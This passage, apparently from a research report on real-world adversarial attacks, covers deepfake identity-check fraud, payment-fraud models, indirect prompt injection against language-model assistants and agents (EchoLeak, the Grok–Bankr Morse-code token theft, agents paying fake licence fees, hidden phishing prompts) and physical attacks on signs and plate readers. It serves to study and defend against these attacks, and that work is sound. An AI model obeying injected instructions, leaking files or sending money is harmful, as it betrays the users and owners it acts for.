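According to MITRE, the American who got past ID.me obtained fake driver's licences with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. The face match was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but the system failed to detect that the licence was forged.

He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. Dozens succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million, more than the $2.5 million in the prosecutors' account cited earlier. That is roughly $19,000 per claim, including those that failed. In May 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

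A case in Ahmedabad, India, involved much smaller sums. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that police arrested four people accused of using general-purpose AI products to make videos of their victims blinking. The gang allegedly played these videos on a screen during official checks and changed the phone numbers linked to the victims' records in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The gang then received the victims' one-time passcodes, opened bank accounts and applied for loans.

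Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) puts most of the loans at 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and the gang's income at 1 million to 1.5 million rupees a year, which would be about 20 to 60 loans a year. Police learned of the fraud after a businessman stopped receiving passcodes. Some Aadhaar equipment operators had changed records for a commission, so the gang relied on corrupt insiders as well as AI.

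In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried to obtain digital certificates that could have let him sign documents as other people. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports that he made 38 attempts using more than 30 people's identities. During video calls, he held up a forged identity card while software changed his face to match it. In one call, the software briefly failed and exposed his real face.

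The certificate company had reported a series of suspicious requests, and investigators traced the suspect through his payments and more than 320 phone lines. Police haven't said how many attempts succeeded, so on the published evidence this case is at level three, an attempt in the wild.

### Official figures and company claims

The US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN (2024), said that banks and other institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. It also said that criminals had opened accounts with identities that were probably AI-generated and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. FinCEN did not say how many accounts were involved, and none of the official sources cited here gives a count of the accounts that criminals opened with synthetic faces in 2025 or 2026.

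Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* cites more recent figures from Interpol, the international police organisation. AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025, and deepfake incidents there increased sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. Both figures cover much more than identity checks.

Companies that sell fraud protection give more specific numbers. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. This figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and a small group could have made many of them. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face*, an AI-drafted interview with the founder of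 another such company, mentions a fraudster who opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. No other source cited here confirms this.

Group-IB also found sellers charging $10 to $50 to create a deepfake image and up to $15 for a ready-made synthetic identity. If a fraudster pays $50 per attempt for a $500 loan, the average profit per attempt is $7 at the 11% success rate from the earlier example and about $120 at the 34% rate. At these prices, a fraudster would gain far more from a better way to pass the liveness test than from a cheaper image.

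### Whether anyone needed computed perturbations

None of the accounts of these frauds mentions a computed perturbation. MITRE breaks the Chinese case into eight steps, including buying photos, animating them and replacing the camera's signal. ATLAS has a category for crafting adversarial data, but none of the eight steps falls under it.

The catalogue does use that category for a 2020 test by MITRE's own researchers. They trained a substitute model on public data, computed a pattern, printed it and used it to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. The test shows that a computed attack can work on a real service, but it took considerably more preparation than buying a video. Even professional testers don't always use computed attacks. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes another test in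 the catalogue, in which a company that sells identity checks simply replaced the camera's feed.

The manipulated videos are still adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the criminals made them to get a wrong result from the liveness test. Police and news reports describe the methods only in outline, so they could have missed a faint perturbation. But the criminals had little reason to add one while ordinary generated faces were getting through. If liveness tests become reliable at detecting generated video, fraudsters might start perturbing the video to hide the signs of generation.

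### Attacks on models that score payments

A fraudster who gets past an identity check still has to carry out the fraud. FinCEN tells banks to look closely at new accounts that make rapid transactions, receive logins from unexpected places or send large sums to gambling sites and cryptocurrency exchanges. Many banks use models to look for such patterns. A transaction-scoring model estimates the risk of fraud for each payment from the payment's details and the customer's history. The bank then approves the payment, blocks it or asks the customer to confirm it.

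Suppose a thief with stolen card details tries to spend $900, and the bank blocks payments that score above 2. The weights are invented:

| What the model considers | Effect on the score | Can the thief change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount is far above the customer's usual spending | +2.0 | Yes, by spending less |
| Customer has never used this shop | +0.8 | Only by choosing another shop |
| Device is unfamiliar | +1.2 | With difficulty |
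| Card has a long record of normal use | −1.0 | No |

The payment scores 3.0, so the bank blocks it. If the thief spends only $300 and the smaller amount adds just 0.8 to the score, the total falls to 1.8 and the payment goes through, but the thief gets $600 less. An attacker who changes a few pixels in a video gives up nothing, because the video still shows the victim's face.

The thief also learns little from each try. A shop may report only that the payment failed, and the cause could be the fraud score, a wrong security code or a lack of funds. After a few failures the bank may block the card, and the thief has to start again with another customer's history.

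A bank may still reverse an approved payment. If there is a 40% chance that it reverses the $300 payment before the thief benefits, the payment's expected value to the thief falls to $180. The risk of reversal deters thieves less when they have already received the goods, because the shop or the bank may bear the loss. FinCEN warns that criminals withdraw money immediately and prefer payments that are hard to reverse, such as international transfers.

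A criminal may find it easier to trick the customer into making the payment, which FinCEN calls authorized push payment fraud. Because the customer uses their own device, the model doesn't add the 1.2 points for an unfamiliar device, and the full $900 payment scores 1.8. Like a fraudster who submits a video of the victim's face, the criminal gives the model genuine signs of the victim instead of disguising their own.

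None of the works cited here tests an attack on a bank's live scoring model, so there is no success rate to compare with the identity frauds. The closest evidence is from the Android malware and network-traffic tests described earlier, where the models also took tables of features as input. The Android attacks nearly always succeeded, but the attackers in both sets of tests could change many features. A card thief can change only a few fields and gets few tries, so would probably do worse, but these studies don't show how much worse.

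### Why access explains most of the difference

Fooling either an identity check or a payment-fraud system can lead directly to money, so the two don't clearly differ in payoff. Some payment fraud is less profitable because payments can be reversed, but a person who takes out a loan in a false name also risks having the lender freeze the account.

Differences in auditability don't explain it either. Cardholders can spot payments they didn't make, but identity checks leave evidence too. FinCEN says institutions often discover synthetic images when they re-check the documents used to open an account. The Chinese, Spanish and Indian cases all led to arrests or prosecutions, yet people had still found these checks worth attacking.

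The largest difference is how much of the input the attacker controls. An applicant supplies the document, the face and, with an injection attack, the whole video signal, whereas a card thief supplies only a few details of one payment and the bank adds the rest from its own records. This is an inference from how the systems work, since nobody has compared attack rates on the two. If it is right, banks could protect identity checks by giving applicants less control, for example by asking those with suspicious applications to come to a branch, where the bank owns the camera.

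## Language-model assistants and agents

One sentence of ordinary English can be enough to fool an assistant built on a language model, whereas fooling an identity check takes a victim's photo and software that can animate it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the sentence in an email, a web page or a document and waits for someone's assistant to read it. This differs from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the chat.

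### Why a model can mistake text for instructions

When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as one text. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, explain that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from outside material. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to give less weight to what follows, but the model still has to determine from the text which sentences to act on, and it may act on a sentence in the page that reads like a request from the user.

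What the attacker gains depends on what the assistant can do. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, a browser or a digital wallet. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani considers an AI a low-risk target if it can only summarise pages, and a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

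| What the assistant can do | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Summarise pages and emails | A summary that promotes a product or makes a phishing email look urgent |
| Read private files and contact outside websites | Copies of the files |
| Run commands on a computer | Deleted data or installed malware |
| Make payments | Money |

If a language-model agent has a payment tool, an attacker who manipulates its output can make it send money directly, whereas a malware author who gets past Gmail's scanner still needs another step to profit.

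### From the first descriptions to theft

Perez and Ribeiro described direct prompt injection in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection in 2023. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) groups both with attacks that use fixed wording, such as telling the model to ignore what came before.

The best-known research case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers found it in June 2025, and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the website Hive Security, an attacker only had to send an email. When Copilot processed the mailbox, hidden instructions in the email could make it send files to the attacker, even if the recipient had not opened the message. EchoLeak is at level two of the evidence scale because researchers showed that the attack worked on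 a real product, but none of the works cited here names a victim.

EchoLeak came about three years after the first descriptions and roughly two years after the academic account of indirect injection. But people were already using prompt injection in the wild:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By October 2024 | At least 5,672 web pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems |
| March 2025 | A user gets the chatbot Grok to send about 4 ETH, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to it |
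| June 2025 | Researchers find EchoLeak |
| July 2025 | A security company reports malicious prompts hidden in emails |
| May 2026 | Someone gets Grok to trigger a transfer of tokens worth up to $200,000 |

The web pages were online at least eight months before EchoLeak. Khodayari and colleagues found them in a web archive from October 2025. About two-thirds of the pages with copies available from a year earlier already had the instructions by then. The first Grok transfer, which Bankless describes, came three months before EchoLeak. The July report, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), followed EchoLeak by about a month.

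Prompt injection therefore went from its first description to a real transfer of money in two to three years. Small computed perturbations have been known since 2013, but none of the works cited here documents a crime that used them.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Two large studies have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected instructions. Google searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for phrases typical of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and had people review the results. Many matches were articles explaining prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or attempts to influence or keep out AI visitors. One injection led AI agents to a page that never finished loading.

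Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

Khodayari and colleagues do give numbers. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their purposes, and some injections appear in more than one row:

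| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, a person or a source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these injections aren't criminal. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators wrote 81% of the injections into their own sites, often apparently to annoy or identify the companies that collect their content. They have a reason to use prompt injection even if it rarely works, since adding a line to a website takes almost no effort.

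The researchers tested 100 of these instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six cases, a model warned about the injection but then followed it.

Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received only the page's text, compared with 1.1% when they received its full code. The code often shows that a sentence is invisible to human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, for raw server responses, but a quarter of those runs failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model. The models had no tools in any of the tests, so the results don't show how often an injection would get an agent to send an email or make a payment.

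### Attempts to make agents pay

In April 2026, Sewani described ten prompt injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live websites. Two targeted payments. One gave an agent the steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed donations to a payment link. Sewani calls the PayPal text a weaponised payload because it is so specific, but does not report that either injection led to a payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

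Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a more developed fraud. Someone built a website that imitated software documentation and filled it with search terms so that agents looking for coding help would find it. In hidden text, they told the agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence, and gave them a way to pay. They offered human developers the same fake licence.

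Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a test environment without real money. The agent paid when it ran on any of four models, which were two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. If agents used all 26 models equally often, the fraudster would earn an average of about 46 cents per visit, or $1,000 from some 2,200 visits. The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, so they probably had another source. The website is therefore at level three, an attempt in the wild, and the payments in the test are evidence that it could succeed.

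A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and contained hidden text instructing AI systems to rank the site first. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine in some of the tests, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site for comparison.

Attackers also use assistants to influence people. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026. The email had a password-protected attachment, and hidden text could make the recipient's assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice email told the assistant to include in its summary a false task asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no losses.

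These emails were meant to fool the assistant that reads the inbox after the filter, whereas the padded phishing emails described earlier were meant to fool the filter itself. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test that suggests this is possible. Forcepoint sent a summariser emails with hidden instructions, which changed its behaviour every time. But the summariser had no protection against injection, so the test doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against commercial assistants.

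Advertisers may also have a use for prompt injection. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report describes 22 techniques for building injections and what the group called the first observed case of someone using an injection to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements.

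There is little evidence that criminals sell or share tools for prompt injection. Sewani found the same wording on several websites and inferred "organized tooling", but people could also have copied it from one another, as Lin suspected researchers did when they hid prompts in their papers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and many of those came from website owners with no criminal purpose. Zscaler has stronger evidence, having linked ten code repositories under one account to similar fake websites. That suggests one fraudster with a reusable method but doesn't show a market.

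### The Grok token transfers

The clearest successful attack involved two AI systems. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it in posts on the social network X. Bankr is a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing instructions to a bot, including in public posts. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. The wallet had collected trading fees because Grok had helped create a token called DRB.

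After the March 2025 transfer, Bankr made its bot ignore Grok's posts. The company later rewrote the bot and left out this protection. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what happened in May 2026:

1. Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider permission to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained an instruction in Morse code.
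3. Grok translated the message and published the result, which was addressed to Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

The attacker deleted the original post, so some details are uncertain. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker had given the wallet its membership token, while CryptoSlate says the attacker found one already there. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* values the transferred tokens at about $174,000 at the time, and CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000.

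It is unclear who should count as the victim. Bankr says that whoever controls Grok's X account, presumably xAI, controls the wallet, but also that nobody at xAI managed it. None of these reports mentions a customer whose wallet was emptied. People who held DRB may have lost money indirectly, because the attacker quickly sold the tokens and a large sale can lower the price.

Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds were returned. The remaining 20% would have been worth about $35,000 on the day of the transfer. Some reports described this amount as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders called the whole transfer theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details.

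This case is at level five because the attacker took control of the money, even though most of it came back. It shows that easy access and an immediate payoff can outweigh good auditability. Anyone could send Grok a message, and a successful attack paid out at once. People noticed the transfer within hours and could trace it, but nobody could cancel it.

Grok may also have done nothing unusual, since translating Morse code is an ordinary request. The translation was harmless until another system treated it as permission to spend money. Restoring the rule that Bankr had dropped would have stopped the attack, but making Grok better at recognising malicious instructions might not have.

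### Plain language or computed suffixes

The attacks described so far in this section used readable sentences or simple codes. Researchers can also compute the attack text with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the 2023 method by Zou and colleagues that Nasr and colleagues adapted to attack Gmail. Against a chat model, the method produces a suffix that looks like nonsense and is added after the attacker's request.

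None of the works cited here reports a computed suffix outside research. The web studies are weak evidence of its absence, because Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for ordinary phrases, which a string of nonsense wouldn't match. Software can look for improbable text, but Khodayari and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for a billion pages. An attacker would probably add the suffix to a readable instruction, though, and a search could find the page through that instruction.

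Attackers have good reasons to prefer plain language. They can write an injection in minutes, use it on any model and understand why it failed. To compute a suffix, they need a model's parameters, which the developers of Grok, Copilot and most other commercial assistants keep private. A suffix computed on an open model might not work on these assistants. In the payoff formula, F is almost zero for a plain sentence and could be thousands of dollars for a computed suffix.

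Computed suffixes would become more attractive if models learned to resist every plain sentence. *Claudini* showed that, given white-box access, they can work on a model trained to resist injection. But as an intermediate option, attackers can now have another language model write and improve the sentences. *Climbing the Hill* describes several such methods, some of which revise the text after each failure, while others train the attacking model by rewarding its successes. These methods optimise the attack without computing a gradient of the target, so they also work on models whose parameters are private.

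### How often injections succeed against current models

The largest public test is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan built the competition with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has run repeatedly since late 2025. Contestants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as deleting data, leaking private information or sending money.

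Gray Swan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 contestants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models do better on this kind of test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This suggests a large improvement for Gemini, but the contestants had written those attacks for other models, so the test was easier than one in which contestants could adapt their attacks to the new models.

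*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) makes a stronger case that defences are catching up with attacks. Earlier papers had reported high success rates against agents that operate a computer, including 98% for one method against GPT-4o. In the new study, none of 140 valid multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked. The researchers also repeated the main techniques from four of the earlier papers, and all 40 attempts failed. The models still resisted when the safety instructions were removed from the prompt, which suggests that the models learned to resist in training.

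Zero successes in 140 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for audits. The test also used attacks that people had designed in advance, and automated attackers can do much better. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) tested an automated attacker on the tasks from Gray Swan's competition. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 28.6% of the time with one try and 42.9% with ten, while human contestants had averaged 1.0% with one try. Of the nine models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept the attacker's success rate low.

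*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found a similar pattern with a group of agents that shared notes as they searched for injections. Every target became considerably less resistant when the attacking agents used a more capable model. A low success rate for human contestants may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model will resist next year's automated attackers. But *Climbing the Hill* found that two earlier automated methods never succeeded against leading models, which left the attacking model with nothing to learn from.

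Even a 0.5% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 39% in 100 tries and 99% in 1,000. An attacker can make those tries on their own subscription to the same assistant, then send victims only the version that worked. The developer may notice the failed attempts and close the account, but it has to distinguish them from the many emails and web pages that honest users submit.

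### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers can also accept that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. CryptoSlate recommends separating an agent's permission to read from its permission to spend, capping how much it can spend, and allowing payments only to approved recipients. Ordinary code outside the language model would enforce these rules, so no prompt could override them. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the Grok attacker could have taken at most $1,000 on the first day. Such safeguards can make an agent less convenient, because one that asks for approval of every payment saves its user less time.

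Spending limits don't help when the assistant only writes a false summary and an employee makes the payment, as in Barracuda's invoice example. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. The approver would need to check with the supplier, because the summary may contain what the attacker wrote.

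## Road signs, number-plate readers and military imagery

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object, but the model receives only a camera's pictures of it, and the change looks different in every picture. An attacker who sends text to a language model avoids this problem because the model receives the text exactly as written. Road signs, number plates and military aircraft all present the problem, but the people who might attack them have very different reasons.

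### What a physical attack has to survive

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main difficulties:

- The distance and angle change constantly as a car approaches a sign.
- Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or the camera.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees or buildings behind it.
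- A camera may not pick up a very small change.
- A printer can't reproduce every colour accurately.

A car also takes many pictures of the same sign and may combine the results, so fooling the model in one picture may achieve nothing.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with these difficulties by computing a change that works on average across many simulated views. They called the method Expectation Over Transformation:

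$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t is a simulated view, such as a rotated or darkened picture, drawn at random from a range T. P is the probability the model assigns to y\*, the wrong label chosen by the attacker. The second term penalises visible differences between the two patterns, measured by d, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

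Suppose there are three views. Pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% in the first view and 1% in the other two, while pattern B gives it 60% in all three. The average logarithm of these probabilities is about −3.1 for A and −0.5 for B, so the method selects B if we ignore the penalty. Optimizing for the first view alone would select A.

The program draws a new set of views at each step, computes the gradient through all of them, and adjusts the pattern. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and printing errors, then 3D-printed a turtle with the pattern. In 100 photos from different viewpoints, a standard image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way less often, 59 times out of 100. Both attacks required white-box access, and covering a wider range of views generally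 required a more visible change.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar idea to road signs, using photographs of real signs and simulated views. They first computed a change across the whole sign to find where the model was most sensitive. They then limited the change to those places, using a few black and white stickers that people might mistake for graffiti. They also penalised colours that a printer would not reproduce accurately.

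To test the stickers, the researchers filmed a stop sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. One classifier labelled the sign a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of sampled frames. On another classifier, different stickers produced the intended wrong label in 87.5% of frames. But the researchers had built both classifiers themselves and cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so this is level-one evidence.

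Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois doubted that such attacks would work on a moving car. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), they altered stop signs using older attacks that had not been optimised over many views, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, a detector found 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of unaltered signs. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. However, the detector already missed most unaltered signs at that distance, and one attack on a separate classifier worked better from further away.

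In October, Lu and colleagues responded to the sticker attack with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photos and videos from the attack. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

They attributed this to the difference between a classifier, which labels a picture that someone has already cropped, and a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. A detector's box is rarely in exactly the right place, so the pattern's position within it keeps shifting. Cropping by hand removes this problem and much of the effect of distance.

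This was a fair criticism of the experiment, but the stickers had been computed for other models. The result showed only that this attack didn't transfer, not that nobody could fool a detector. In December, three of the four critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, including with physical objects, though they needed large changes. Eykholt's group also reported an improved sticker attack on YOLO that month.

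### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested whether these attacks would work on cars that people could buy, and claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers used altered speed-limit signs, had only black-box access to the system, and reported consistent results in real driving conditions.

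A broader test gave a much less alarming result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks, meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented in 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference. The researchers had to reproduce all three methods because none had public code, and they computed each attack on two public machine-learning models.

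Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The researchers tested each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

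An attack that succeeds a third of the time would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so three failures don't prove that an attack never works. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one they tested.

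### How a car's memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. In one test, the researchers showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. These three cars still responded as though the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the model throughout the approach, because a single correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make the car respond to a fake sign, the attacker needs only one false detection. If the approach contains m periods in which the car could detect a sign, and the attack has an independent chance x of success in each, the chances are:

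$$P(\text{hide})=x^m \qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five periods and a 50% chance of success in each, the attacker hides the sign only 3.1% of the time but creates a fake one 96.9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to re-examine the published attacks. Even with white-box access, the sticker method's average success rate at hiding a sign was 56.8% when they counted individual frames, but only 6.6% when they allowed for memory. Transfer attacks using another method had an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. These estimates come from tests on public models, since the researchers didn't try fake signs on the cars.

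Memory doesn't fully explain why attacks on the cars failed, because the car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled had it. The cars that resisted may have used models too different from the public ones for the attacks to transfer.

### Who would attack a road sign

A successful attack on a road sign could injure or kill someone, but it gives the attacker no obvious way to make money. The likely motives are sabotage, revenge or a wish to discredit a carmaker. As Gilmer and colleagues argued, knocking over or covering the sign would be easier, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

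One possible advantage of a computed pattern is that human drivers could still read the sign, so the pattern might affect only automated cars and stay in place for longer. An attacker could rent the same model of car to test the pattern, as Wang and colleagues did. But if the car only displays the sign to help its driver, the driver can still see the real sign and stop.

None of the works cited here documents a malicious attack that used a computed pattern to fool a car's sign recognition. After a crash, an investigator might mistake a few stickers on a sign for graffiti, but such attacks are probably rare because there is no profit in them.

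### Patterns on number plates

Drivers may want to fool number-plate cameras to avoid tolls and fines, or because they object to a record of where they have been. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against AI-powered plate readers, estimates that there are more than 130,000 of them on American streets, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Flock Safety, a leading manufacturer, says more than 5,000 law-enforcement agencies use its technology.

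A plate reader first finds the plate in a picture, then converts its characters into text. An attacker can try to make the first step miss the plate or the second step misread it. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes YouTuber Benn Jordan's method for confusing these readers with "adversarial noise". Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (September 2025) also covers his work. Neither article shows how often his method would defeat a roadside camera in traffic, at different distances or at night.

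Unlike most attackers in this report, a driver might have a real use for a subtle pattern. An opaque cover can stop any camera from reading a number plate, but a police officer will notice it. A pattern that makes the plate unreadable only to cameras would be less obvious, but an officer may still notice it and could identify the vehicle from the plate.

A car may still be identifiable when its number plate can't be read, because the reader system can also record its make, model and bumper stickers, according to Hackaday. Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) concerns the same limitation. Some opponents have vandalised the cameras instead. Vandalism takes no knowledge of machine learning, but it only stops the cameras that are damaged, whereas a pattern that fools the software could work on many cameras along a driver's route.

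### Florida's law on obscured plates

Florida has made it a crime to buy or own a "license plate obscuring device". According to the Florida Senate's summary, the penalties depend on what the person does:

| Conduct | Offence |
|---|---|
| Buying or possessing a device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid detection for it | Third-degree felony |

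Obscuring a plate went from a non-criminal traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2025). An earlier draft from the Florida House of Representatives (2025) would have made interfering with a plate a third-degree felony.

The final text of the law covers plates that people can't read and also interference with "the ability to record" a plate's main details. A pattern that fooled only cameras could therefore be illegal, even if police officers could read the number. The Miami Herald lists sprays, coatings and products marketed to defeat toll readers among the banned items, so the law also covers much cruder methods.

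Florida probably didn't pass the law in response to Jordan's video. LobbyTools' *HB 253 Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025) dates the bill to 27 January 2025, nearly eight months before Hackaday's article. The bill became law in May and took effect on 1 October. The article appeared shortly before the law took effect, which may explain why the law and the video seem connected.

The penalties can outweigh the savings. Florida's maximum fine for a second-degree misdemeanour is $500. If a driver avoids a $5 toll on each trip, a 1% chance per trip of receiving that fine cancels the gain, because 0.01 × $500 = $5. A driver who wants to avoid surveillance may value success more highly, but can't easily tell whether the pattern worked. A missing toll bill is at least a clue, but drivers don't normally find out whether a police camera has read their plate.

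### Tyres on Russian bombers

A military force may gain far more than a driver from fooling a camera. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

Her statement supports the idea that tyres can affect image recognition, but she gave no success rate and didn't identify a weapon that had missed because of them. The statement also doesn't establish why Russia used the tyres, and observers had suggested other purposes, such as protecting the aircraft from small drones or reducing the heat visible to a sensor. If Russia meant to fool automated targeting, the tyres were an adversarial example in the broad sense, and the public evidence puts them at level three.

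Tyres on an aircraft could plausibly confuse a model by breaking up the outline of the wings, especially if the model was trained only on pictures of uncovered aircraft. The effect might not last, because an enemy that has satellite pictures of planes with tyres on them can add similar pictures to the training data.

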